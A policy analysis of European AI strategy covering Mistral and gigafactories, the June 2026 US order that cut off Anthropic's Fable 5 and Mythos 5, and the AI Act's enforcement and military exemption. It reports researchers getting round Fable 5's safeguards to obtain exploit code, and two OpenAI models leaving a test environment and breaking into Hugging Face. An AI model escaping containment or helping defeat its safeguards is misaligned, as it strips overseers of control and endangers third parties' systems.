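Mistral is the Union's best-known developer of general-purpose models. It makes the chatbot Le Chat and runs one of the Union's largest AI data centres, in Paris, but has not kept pace with OpenAI or with Chinese developers like DeepSeek, as McNeil reports. Its 1.7 billion euro funding round, which ASML led, would not have covered the private share of the 3 billion euro gigafactory described above.

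Mistral's latest partnerships are mostly with European manufacturers. On the day EFAI launched, eight companies, including Mistral, ASML, Airbus, BMW and Siemens, announced joint projects at a summit in Paris. Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity for advanced models, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race*. Mistral will also work with BMW and Siemens to build models for vehicle design and safety testing, and with Airbus on low-emission aircraft.

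These projects could make Mistral more valuable to European industry without bringing it closer to the frontier. A carmaker needs a model that can interpret its crash tests, and an older general-purpose model adapted to the company's data may be good enough. The computing project with ASML matters more for frontier AI, because Mistral would not have to share that capacity with hundreds of public research projects. The project's size will determine whether Mistral can train much larger models.

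### Why smaller groups of states keep forming

Membership of these schemes varies. Eighteen member states signed the gigafactory agreement, seven founded EFAI, and an industrial AI project of September 2026 involves 19 states. Luxembourg and the Netherlands co-founded EFAI but are not among the 18 signatories listed in Balkan Green Energy News' *EU opens AI Gigafactories call*.

Money explains this better than national vetoes do. No single government could block the change to the EuroHPC regulation, because the Council adopted it by a procedure that needs only a majority. But the Union's budget is fixed until 2027, so most new funding has to come from national governments, and no Union law can make a government pay for a computing centre. Governments that hope to host a site, or whose countries have a strong AI industry, have the most reason to contribute.

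Member states that do not join can benefit without paying. EuroHPC must open the Union's share of gigafactory time to users in every member state, including the nine that did not sign, and anyone will be able to read EFAI's published research. This is free-riding: contributing little to a shared good because others will pay for it. A small group is a reasonable response, because its members can start without waiting for the rest.

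The need to satisfy many governments also makes it harder to concentrate computing power. The Commission first planned up to five gigafactories and now plans up to seven. During the negotiations, the Council changed the proposal to let a single gigafactory be split across several sites, even in different countries, as long as at least one site reached full scale and fast links connected them all.

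Seven gigafactories would add at least 700,000 chips, more than doubling the computing power of the existing AI factories. If those chips were all in one place, they would be enough for a serious attempt at a frontier model. Seven separate sites would serve more researchers and companies and be easier for governments to justify to voters, but each would be only half the size of xAI's 2025 centre.

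### Does the spending make the Union a race participant?

Emmanuel Macron said at the Paris summit, "We can win this race and we want to win this race," but the European Union has not yet acted accordingly.

To take part in the race, a bloc needs a developer at or near the frontier, and the Union has none. Mistral comes closest, but the Commission cannot order a private company to train a particular model.

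The plan behind the gigafactories is meant to make the Union "a global leader in AI", but the funding does not match that aim. Public funding is capped at 10 billion euros, which is at most a fiftieth of von der Leyen's estimate of what technological sovereignty would cost. EFAI comes closer to a frontier programme, but its budget is the size of a research institute's.

It is harder to judge whether the Union is adjusting its effort to its rivals' moves. At the Paris summit von der Leyen said investment was needed because the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technologies over the past year. She was reacting to their control over supply, not to an advance in their models. The Union could therefore be investing as a customer that fears losing its supplier rather than as a competitor.

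#### The envoy's deadline

On 30 November 2026, the Union's special envoy for AI industrial strategy presented a plan to the Commission that called for simpler rules, faster certification and more investment. The envoy warned that Europe has 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026).

That period will end between late November 2027 and late May 2028, when EFAI will have been running for about a year at most. A gigafactory consortium chosen in spring 2027 would have roughly a year to build its site, install the chips and train a model. If the envoy is right, the present plans are too slow to close the gap, even if they stay on schedule.

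#### The argument that catching up costs too much

The opposite view is that the Union should not try to catch up. The cost of a leading model keeps rising, and the leading companies will have built larger centres by the time a European site opens. A centre with 100,000 chips, exceptional in 2024, will be ordinary by 2028. European consortia also pay more for electricity and have less private capital than American companies. On this view, governments would do better to adapt existing models for hospitals, factories and armies. The best open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, and a European company can download them without paying for their training.

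The weak point in this argument is the assumption that foreign companies will keep publishing good models. The Chinese developers of the best open-weight models could stop releasing new ones, or Beijing could forbid it. Europe would keep the models it had already downloaded, but they would soon fall behind.

The two sides disagree less about the gigafactories than they appear to. The regulation defines a gigafactory as a centre for running very large models as well as training them. Running models for many users takes a great deal of computing power, but requests can easily be handled separately, so the chips do not all need to be in one place. Seven sites across Europe would suit this well. They could keep Mistral's models or a downloaded open-weight model available to hospitals and ministries if an American supplier withdrew access. That would make the gigafactories worth building even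 if no European company ever trained a frontier model in them.

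## Reliance on American models and the June 2026 cut-off

In June 2026, a US export order took Anthropic's two leading models offline for 18 days. The outage showed European governments the effects of losing an American AI supplier, and it was an unplanned test of the Union's response to a security shock.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5, which blocks requests that might help a hacker, was on general sale. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer blocks, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing.

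At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes an order to stop all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and one other model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison recorded in *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that Fable 5 stopped answering at 9:59 pm, about 4 am on Saturday in Brussels. Anthropic's older models kept working.

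The government and Anthropic disagree about the reason for the order. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic found that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could do the same. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nachez's *The United States cuts off access to Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) sets out both accounts and cites a source who said the company had 90 minutes to respond.

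#### The legal basis

The department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice telling one company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions it relied on:

- a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security;
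- a section of the export regulations that allows the department to require a licence when an item might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

Neither provision fits the order easily. The second concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national, including those of American allies. It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, because the weights never leave the company's servers. The department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it the power to control such use.

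The department could argue that access to a model eventually transfers the technology, because a foreign laboratory can train its own model on another model's answers, a method called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this defence but finds it weak, since the regulations do not treat merely potential access to a technology as a release of it.

An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. The department lifted the order a week later. Even a legally weak order can cut off foreign customers, because companies must comply within hours and court cases take much longer.

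#### How it ended

On 26 June the department exempted certain "trusted partners" from the restriction on Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored access for some American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. The department lifted the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's other partners, including foreign ones.

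Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, cooperate on rules for future models and report malicious activity to the US government. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick also said the department could bring the restrictions back. OpenAI meanwhile limited its GPT-5.6 model to approved partners at the government's request, so Washington can restrict access without a formal order.

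### Whether the order was aimed at Europe

Many European politicians described the order as a "kill switch" that Washington could use against them. The law professor Théodore Christakis disagrees in *The Anthropic episode* (2026). The administration reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model for everyone, including Americans. Export control was the quickest legal tool available, and it applies only to foreigners. On this reading, the order covered only foreigners because of the law used, not because Washington wanted to punish allies.

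The argument is persuasive about the first two weeks, when Americans lost the models too. It explains less about 26 June, when the department could choose whom to exempt and the organisations that regained Mythos 5 were American. The government may simply have found domestic organisations easier to vet, but foreign customers still had to wait. A French hospital's security team, for example, remained without the model while an American power company's team went back to work.

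Christakis also argues that the nationality rule was a poor security measure, because it shut out allied cyber-defenders and did not cover American criminals. Whatever the motive for the rule, the EU did depend on American models.

### The European response, day by day

On Saturday 13 June, national politicians reacted first, and separately. *'Wake-up call'* (Rennolds, 2026) collects statements from France, the Netherlands and Britain. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for Europe, called for more investment and support for innovators. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election, listed Mistral among several French companies that could compete with American ones. The French far-right leader Jordan Bardella called for more support for Mistral and the rest of the AI industry. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wanted the Netherlands to speed up work on its own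 models.

The Commission first responded publicly on Sunday 14 June, when a spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said that emergency measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" and that officials were studying the effect on European users (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*).

**Monday 15 June.** Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said Europe was an economic opportunity and "not a security risk", according to Xinhua's *EU official says Europe not security risk after US AI access cut* (2026). In Paris, the French AI and Digital Council, a national advisory body, published proposals for reducing digital dependence in *Dependence Day?* (2026).

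On Wednesday 17 June, the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, were meeting in Evian, France, with Amodei and other AI executives as guests. Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026) reports that Emmanuel Macron led the talks on access and had already discussed options with Amodei. The leaders discussed a scheme that would let "trusted partners", either countries or companies, use advanced American models for cyber-defence. *Macron says he expects progress on broadening access to Anthropic's Mythos* (Stargardter, 2026) reports Macron's argument that nobody would buy American AI if Washington might shut it off at any moment.

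Von der Leyen, representing the Union, told the same meeting that both sides had an interest in Europeans using the best models. The French prime minister, Sébastien Lecornu, had taken a harder line earlier that week, saying that Europe could not depend on the goodwill of partners able to cut off access, according to ICTbusiness' *G7 Summit Brought US-EU AI Cooperation into Focus*. France was negotiating for access at the same time.

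The 27 national leaders met in Brussels on Thursday 18 and Friday 19 June, while the models were still offline. Their conclusions (European Council, 2026) run to 62 paragraphs and do not mention AI or the American order. The defence section calls for fewer strategic dependencies in general and names drones, air defence and satellites as priorities. The omission does not prove indifference, because officials negotiate these texts in advance and the war in Ukraine and the Middle East took up much of the agenda. Still, the only body that brings together all the governments controlling Europe's armed forces took no joint position on the cut-off while it was happening.

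### Cyber-defence and military users

Few European organisations could have come to depend on Fable 5, which had been on sale for only three days. Losing Mythos 5 mattered more to security teams. Anthropic describes it as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

A European team that needed a substitute had four options, none of them as capable:

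- an older Anthropic model, such as Claude Opus 4.8;
- a model from OpenAI, which Washington could also restrict;
- an open-weight model on the team's own servers, although the strongest of these are Chinese;
- a Mistral model, which would be European but further from the frontier.

The Union could do little for military users. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, serves civilian bodies, while national governments run military cyber-defence. A defence ministry that had built a system around Mythos 5 would have had to replace the model on its own. France was better placed than most because its forces already had Mistral's models on French infrastructure.

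### The July plan

On 7 July 2026 the European Commission published its response to AI-assisted hacking, the *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the plan contains nine measures, none with legal force.

The most important measure is a "blueprint" for access, due by the end of 2026. It will recommend criteria for AI companies to use in deciding which European organisations receive models with advanced hacking abilities. It will also set out what the Union should do if a company or a foreign government withdraws access, though the Commission has not yet said which steps it would include. Companies will not have to follow the blueprint. The Commission will also explore buying access jointly, so that several governments could negotiate as one customer.

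ENISA and the Commission's research centre will also build a platform for testing AI in cyber-defence, but participants must arrange their own access to the models. The EU plans its own capacity for evaluating frontier models in 2027, because most independent evaluators are outside the EU.

A working group of the Commission, ENISA, the European Defence Agency and member states will examine the risks of using frontier AI in military systems. The Commission's examples of organisations that should qualify for access include national authorities and critical infrastructure operators, but not armed forces. The blueprint will need to settle whether a defence ministry qualifies as a national authority.

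The plan came with little money. The Commission cites 200 million euros for AI and cybersecurity research and 100 million for investment in defence technology companies, both from existing programmes. Meta, the American owner of Facebook, expects to spend about 125 billion dollars on capital investment in 2026, or roughly 300 million euros a day, which is as much as the two sums combined.

### What was already planned

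European leaders have often cited the cut-off as a reason for their AI policies, but most of those policies predate it. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, governments had been pressing for a cybersecurity plan since Anthropic launched its first Mythos model in April. Landauro reported for Reuters that the Commission had already met Anthropic four or five times by 11 May.

| Measure | Before 12 June | Afterwards |
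|---|---|---|
| Laws to expand European cloud, AI and chip industries | Proposed on 3 June, after several delays | Under discussion |
| AI gigafactories | Announced in February 2025 | Call for bids opened on 30 July |
| ENISA's access to Mythos | Under discussion with Anthropic | Restricted access, after further lobbying |
| Cybersecurity plan | Under pressure from governments since April | Published on 7 July, with a commitment to prepare for withdrawn access |
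| "Trusted partners" scheme | No public proposal | Discussed by G7 leaders on 17 June |

The clearest effects of the cut-off are the discussions on trusted partners and the promise of contingency measures. It may also have sped up existing work, including the shared research laboratory that seven governments launched in December. The idea for the laboratory was probably older than the order, since in July the Commission described a similar project with France and Germany as continuing. No large new budget followed in the summer.

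National leaders returned to the subject at the Dublin summit on 13 November, five months after the order. Because the meeting was informal, they adopted no formal conclusions, and Costa's aims of faster adoption and fewer dependencies did not commit any government to spending money. By then, the Union's competitiveness debate and the American lead in AI would have been reason enough to meet even without the cut-off.

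### What divided authority changed

Divided defence authority did not cause the loss of access, because the European Union would have been a foreign customer even with a single army. Britain has one government, one defence ministry and an AI Security Institute that helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet it lost the models on the same night, as did Japan.

The division of defence authority had more effect on the response. The Commission treated the order as a problem of trade, technology and civilian cybersecurity because it has powers and staff in those fields. It proposed guidance, testing and investment. Macron negotiated directly with Amodei and had other resources, including his position as host of the G7, a national AI company and authority over the French armed forces. The Union's influence in those talks came partly from France, which has an interest in Mistral selling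 its models to other Europeans.

The episode is much weaker evidence about vetoes, because no government proposed a joint defence measure that unanimity could have blocked. The cut-off was also short and affected new products. A six-month loss of a model that several armies used for targeting or network defence would be a harder test, because governments would have to decide whether to share their remaining capacity and whom to serve first.

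Nor did the shock make the Union behave like a race participant, since the Commission's quickest move was to seek better terms of access.

### Guaranteed access or a European model

The cut-off sharpened the argument over whether Europe should secure access to foreign models or develop its own. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which a group of independent experts began in May and published in September, describes guaranteed access to frontier AI as crucial. It covers both strategies but concentrates on foreign models, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. No government or company funded the document, and its contributors did not all endorse every part.

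The Commission estimates that European frontier AI would need hundreds of billions of euros, most of which private investors would have to supply. By comparison, Fortune (2026) reported in June that Mistral was in talks to raise 3.5 billion dollars. The Commission nevertheless argues that failing to build could cost even more, since the gap in capability grows every year, but it gives no figure for that loss.

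Researchers disagreed about how Europe should respond to the cut-off, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Konrad Rieck of the Technical University of Berlin wants Europe to develop and run its own models because American ones can disappear at any time. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen says Europe needs several providers, since companies may stop publishing open-weight models. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe cannot match models like Mythos and should bargain for access.

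They disagree about whether Europe would reach the frontier even if it spent the money. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen notes that Mistral has fallen far behind and that Germany lacks large data centres and enough electricity. They also disagree about whether a promise of access would survive a security scare in Washington. The June order is strong evidence against relying on commercial contracts alone, because Anthropic had to obey its government whatever it had promised its customers. A useful guarantee would have to come from the US government, and Europe would need some way to deter Washington from breaking it.

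Building models in Europe would not by itself end its dependence on foreign cloud providers. European companies' share of Europe's cloud market has fallen from about 29% in 2017 to 15%, while three foreign companies hold more than 70%. Aura Salla, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, argues that this infrastructure is a bigger weakness than the models themselves (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*).

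#### What could make a guarantee hold

The Union has about 450 million people, and American AI companies want to sell to them. Macron's argument at Evian relied on this. Commercial pressure works slowly, but it gives the companies a reason to lobby Washington against another cut-off. The AI Act also lets the Commission fine developers or order a model off the market. That power is useless as retaliation for a cut-off, since Europeans would already have lost the model, and the law allows it only for managing risks.

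Röttger suggests linking access to American models to investment in European data centres. European governments could offer an American developer land, electricity connections and public contracts in return for a guaranteed share of computing capacity. The developer would have expensive assets in Europe that depended on good relations. US law would still bind the company, so the data centre would make a cut-off more costly but would not prevent it.

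Röttger also wants credible trade threats, which a single member state usually could not veto. The Union's anti-coercion law, adopted in 2023, permits countermeasures when a foreign country restricts trade to force a change in European policy. It would suit an openly political cut-off better than the June order, in which Washington demanded nothing from the Union.

**ASML.** The Dutch government could threaten to withhold the company's lithography machines, but the Union could not do so itself.

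These threats carry a security risk that a trade ministry cannot assess alone. Most member states rely on American military protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw in return. The Commission would make the trade threat, but the national governments would bear the risk, and those nearest Russia have the most to lose. They could resist a confrontation over AI even if a majority supported it. Divided defence authority therefore weakens the Union's bargaining position even in trade, where its legal powers are strongest.

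#### The gap on military AI

The September strategy excludes military AI, although its contributors consider the subject important and urgent. The omission matters because a deal that suits hospitals and banks may not suit armies. The US government could promise civilian access while keeping the right to refuse military uses. Even if the promise covered military uses, defence ministries might not want to send classified information to an American company's servers.

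Governments could combine the two strategies, using American models for most civilian work and European ones for the armed forces. The Commission leans this way, saying that sensitive uses, including defence, need AI under European control. France's agreement with Mistral already takes this approach. The drawback is that the European models are less capable. The Commission expects frontier hacking abilities to spread to criminals over time, so people attacking a military network could have better AI than those defending it.

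## Regulation and its military exemption

Any company that sells AI in the Union has to follow the Union's rules, wherever it is based. This gives the Commission some power over frontier models even though no European company makes one. The main law is the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024. It sets duties for the developers of the most capable models but exempts AI that serves only military, defence or national security purposes.

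### Duties for the most capable models

The Act treats models and systems differently. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product that uses one, such as a chatbot or a program that sorts job applications. Most of the Act covers systems, with stricter rules for riskier uses. A separate set of rules, which took effect on 2 August 2025, covers general-purpose models.

The heaviest duties fall on developers of models with "systemic risk", a risk of large-scale harm that comes from a model's unusual capabilities and can spread through the many products that rely on it. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations, a tenth of the threshold in California's 2025 law on frontier AI. At the chip speed assumed earlier, EFAI, the shared laboratory of seven member states, could reach the EU threshold in about a month.

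Lawmakers chose computing power as the measure because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The measure is crude, since better methods produce the same abilities with fewer calculations. The Commission can therefore change the threshold or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and a developer can argue that a model above it poses none.

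A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Article 55 then requires it to:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models;
- protect the model and its computers against theft and attack.

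The Act does not specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts supplied the detail in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Its safety chapter covers four dangers: help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, powerful cyberattacks, loss of human control, and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign must decide in advance which levels of risk they would not accept and send the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. The deadline for reporting an incident is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm.

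The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it. xAI accepted only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

For the first year developers had to follow these rules, but the Commission could not penalise them. That changed on 2 August 2026. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, sets out the new powers by article:

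- demand documents and information (Article 91);
- evaluate a model and demand access to it (Article 92);
- require corrective measures (Article 93), which can include withdrawing the model from the market;
- impose fines (Article 101).

A fine can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover, so a company with a turnover of 50 billion euros could owe 1.5 billion.

Officials prefer to start with talks, called technical compliance dialogues, and to use formal powers if those fail, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The AI Office still sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers. Mätzler had found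 the AI Office very cooperative until then and sees the requests as a sign that it now expects companies to be ready.

In July OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through Parliament, complained that the Union had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. If it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the code, OpenAI had five days to report it, but Benifei's complaint does not show whether the company missed that deadline.

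In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the number of safety incidents, where the Union was affected, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The Commission has not announced a fine under the model rules or ordered a model off the market.

The Union's capacity to go further is limited. The unit that evaluates models has 36 staff, as Stan (2026) notes in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Uuk describes an open letter in which several civil society groups and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, point out that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the Union to be able to check for itself claims about computing power and test results.

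Slow enforcement would be in line with the closest precedent, the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the Commission opened several cases against large platforms in the law's first year without fining anyone, but that platforms still began to take the law more seriously. The Commission issued its first fine, 120 million euros against X, in December 2025, almost two years after opening the case.

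### Reaching developers outside the Union

According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, these powers apply to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the Union, and the Commission can fine a company just for refusing a request for information. Developers from outside the Union must also appoint a representative there. American companies with large European sales have a strong reason to comply.

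The rules are harder to enforce against a developer that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe, as some Chinese companies do. The Commission would struggle to collect a fine, and ordering the model's withdrawal would not delete copies that people had already downloaded. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties for those changes if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Few European companies adapting a Chinese model would come near that level.

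#### Do European rules spread abroad?

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for foreign companies and governments adopting Union rules they are not obliged to follow. The Union's data protection law is the usual example. Whether the AI Act has the same effect depends on how much it costs a company to treat Europeans differently from everyone else.

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) sets out both sides of the argument over whether companies will apply EU AI rules outside Europe. To follow the data protection law, companies had to rebuild the systems that stored their data, and keeping a second, weaker system for other countries made little sense. Christoph argues that AI is different, because a company can sell one model everywhere and write the extra documents only for Europe. Iradukunda,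 by contrast, argued in 2025 that the code's safety measures apply to the model itself, so a separate version for each market would cost too much.

The evidence supports each of them on different duties. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have different safeguards on the same underlying model, so a developer can vary some protections by customer and could vary them by country. Security is harder to vary by country, because a company that protects its weights from theft to satisfy the Commission protects them for customers everywhere. A developer also need not repeat a test for dangerous abilities for each market.

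Foreign governments have copied the topics of the Union's AI rules more than their legal force. Schwab and colleagues examined 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer, including the Union. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the Union required model developers to carry out evaluations. California regulates frontier developers, but its law relies on concepts such as "catastrophic risk" that have no direct counterpart in the AI Act.

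### The 2026 amendment

In 2026 the Union amended the Act through a package called the AI Omnibus, which mainly delayed the rules for high-risk systems, such as programs that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a school place. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that rules for most of these systems will apply from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and rules for those inside regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The Commission had argued that the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

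The amendment also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit images of people without their consent, from 2 December 2026. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still began on the original date.

### Why the Act does not cover armies

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies to any type of organisation, so a private contractor has the same exemption as a ministry. Under the same article, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security.

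The Commission's 2021 proposal excluded systems developed or used exclusively for military purposes. In their joint position of December 2022, governments added defence and national security and dropped "exclusively". The final text kept the wider list of purposes but restored "exclusively", which limits the exemption for products that also have civilian customers.

The official reasons for the exemption, given in a recital (an explanatory paragraph at the start of the law), are that the treaties leave national security to member states and that international law is a better framework for regulating the use of lethal force. Governments also had a practical concern. In *La Quadrature du Net*, a 2020 judgment on phone and internet records, the Court of Justice rejected their argument that Union law did not cover orders requiring telecoms companies to keep data for national security, and held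 that Union privacy law applied. The clause about private organisations looks like a response to that ruling, because it prevents the Act from reaching an army or an intelligence service through its suppliers.

#### A model for hospitals and an army

Suppose a French company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 calculations. Hospitals buy a program that uses the model to decide which emergency patients to treat first, and the army commissions one that ranks possible targets. The table shows how the Act would treat each product.

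| Product | Does the Act apply? | Who has duties |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes, because civilian customers can buy it | The developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents |
| Hospital program | Yes, as a high-risk system once those rules apply | The supplier and the hospitals |
| Army targeting program | No | None under the Act; the laws of war still apply |
| Army medical service using the hospital program | In part | The supplier, but not the army |
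| Army program on loan to civilian rescuers after a flood | Yes, during the civilian use | The rescue service must make sure it complies |

Selling to an army does not free the developer from the rules on AI models, so soldiers benefit from tests that the Commission requires to protect civilians. This protection weakens once the army runs its own copy of the model. If the army retrains it to stop refusing questions about explosives, the developer's safety tests no longer describe the version in use, and nobody has to repeat them.

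The exemption can also keep developers from learning about flaws in their models. If the army finds that the model sometimes invents details when it summarises a long report, the hospitals' version probably has the same flaw. But the Act does not require the army to tell the developer, and the government could invoke its treaty right to withhold security information. The developer cannot report an incident it has not been told about.

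A model that a company trained for one army and never offered to anyone else would be a harder case. Article 2(3) mentions AI systems but not models, so a lawyer could argue that the model rules still apply. But to enforce them, the Commission would have to demand a secret military model from a national government, which would invoke its national security powers.

### Autonomous weapons and the Union's common position

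Because the Act excludes military AI, governments have to agree any common limits through diplomacy. The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. Each EU member state takes part in its own right, and the Union adds a common position that all 27 have accepted.

In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 39 states that were ready to start negotiations based on a draft text. Its *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) lists 14 EU member states among them, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania are not on the list, nor is the Netherlands, which was chairing the talks. A state's absence from the list does not prove that it was opposed.

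*Twelve Countries Say No to Banning Autonomous Weapons* (Fleck, 2026) names two EU member states, Estonia and Poland, among the 12 opponents of a ban, using data from the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. The Netherlands takes an intermediate position. In a 2025 speech, *UNGA 1C80*, the Dutch delegation recognised the "military necessity of autonomous capabilities" but wanted clear rules wherever existing law falls short.

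The common position was vaguer than the 39 states' statement. In a working paper of November 2025, the European Union (2025) said that people must keep "context-appropriate human judgment and control" over autonomous weapons. It supported the "two-tier" approach, which would ban some of these weapons and restrict the rest, and expected concrete results by the end of 2026. It did not call for a legally binding treaty.

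Nearly 130 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). On 21 November the parties to the convention agreed to develop rules within two years, but left open whether these would be binding. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Governments produced a result by the deadline in the Union's 2025 position, but it was only an agreement to keep working until 2028.

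Any party can block a consensus and Russia was willing to, so the Union's divisions did not cause this outcome. Some observers suggest that supporters of a treaty leave the convention and negotiate among themselves, and the divisions would matter more if they did. Governments that wanted to ban landmines took this route in the 1990s and produced the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have since begun to withdraw from it, as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* records. All five border Russia, and they would probably hesitate to join a similar treaty on autonomous weapons.

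### Three explanations for the record

#### Restraint by conviction

One explanation is that Europeans restrain AI because they believe it is dangerous. In support of this view, the Union has passed binding duties that no other jurisdiction in the study by Schwab and colleagues has matched, and half of its member states were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons. The European Parliament called for a ban on weapons without meaningful human control as early as 2018.

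Governments have been less committed to restraint when it would harm their own interests. In November 2023, when Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha hoped to compete with American companies, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties for general-purpose models with codes of conduct. France also signed the statement on autonomous weapons but later opposed a United Nations resolution on AI in the command of nuclear weapons. Only nine countries voted against the resolution, and the United Nations record shows that France, the only EU member with nuclear weapons, was the only one among them. Finland supported negotiations on autonomous weapons while it was leaving the Mine Ban Treaty.

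#### Power over markets but not armies

A second explanation is that the Union regulates what its treaties let it regulate. This fits the scope of the AI Act almost exactly, since the Act covers civilian products but not armies. It also explains why the common position on weapons was so cautious, since every government had to accept it. The European Defence Fund's ban on some autonomous weapons fits too, because it restricts only how the Union spends its own money.

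The treaties only partly explain the exemption. Governments could have agreed to restrain their armies through national laws or a separate treaty, but chose not to. They also made the exemption wider than the Commission had proposed. The limits on the Union's powers are therefore partly a choice that governments keep making, and the war in Ukraine has made that choice more attractive to them. The treaties also do not explain the delays of 2026, because the Union has full power to regulate high-risk civilian systems.

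#### No real restraint

Critics say the rules restrain nobody who matters. Anton Leicht, whose work Schwab and colleagues discuss, argues that the Act has faltered through repeated delays and that enforcing it against frontier developers is politically fragile. The amendment did delay other parts of the Act, but it left the model rules on schedule.

No one has measured the Act's effect on safety practice well. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023 and Google did in 2024, before the code of practice existed, so a company that tests its models carefully in 2026 might have done so without the Act. Better evidence of an effect is what companies now tell the Commission, which can demand answers about incidents that it previously had to learn about from companies' public posts.

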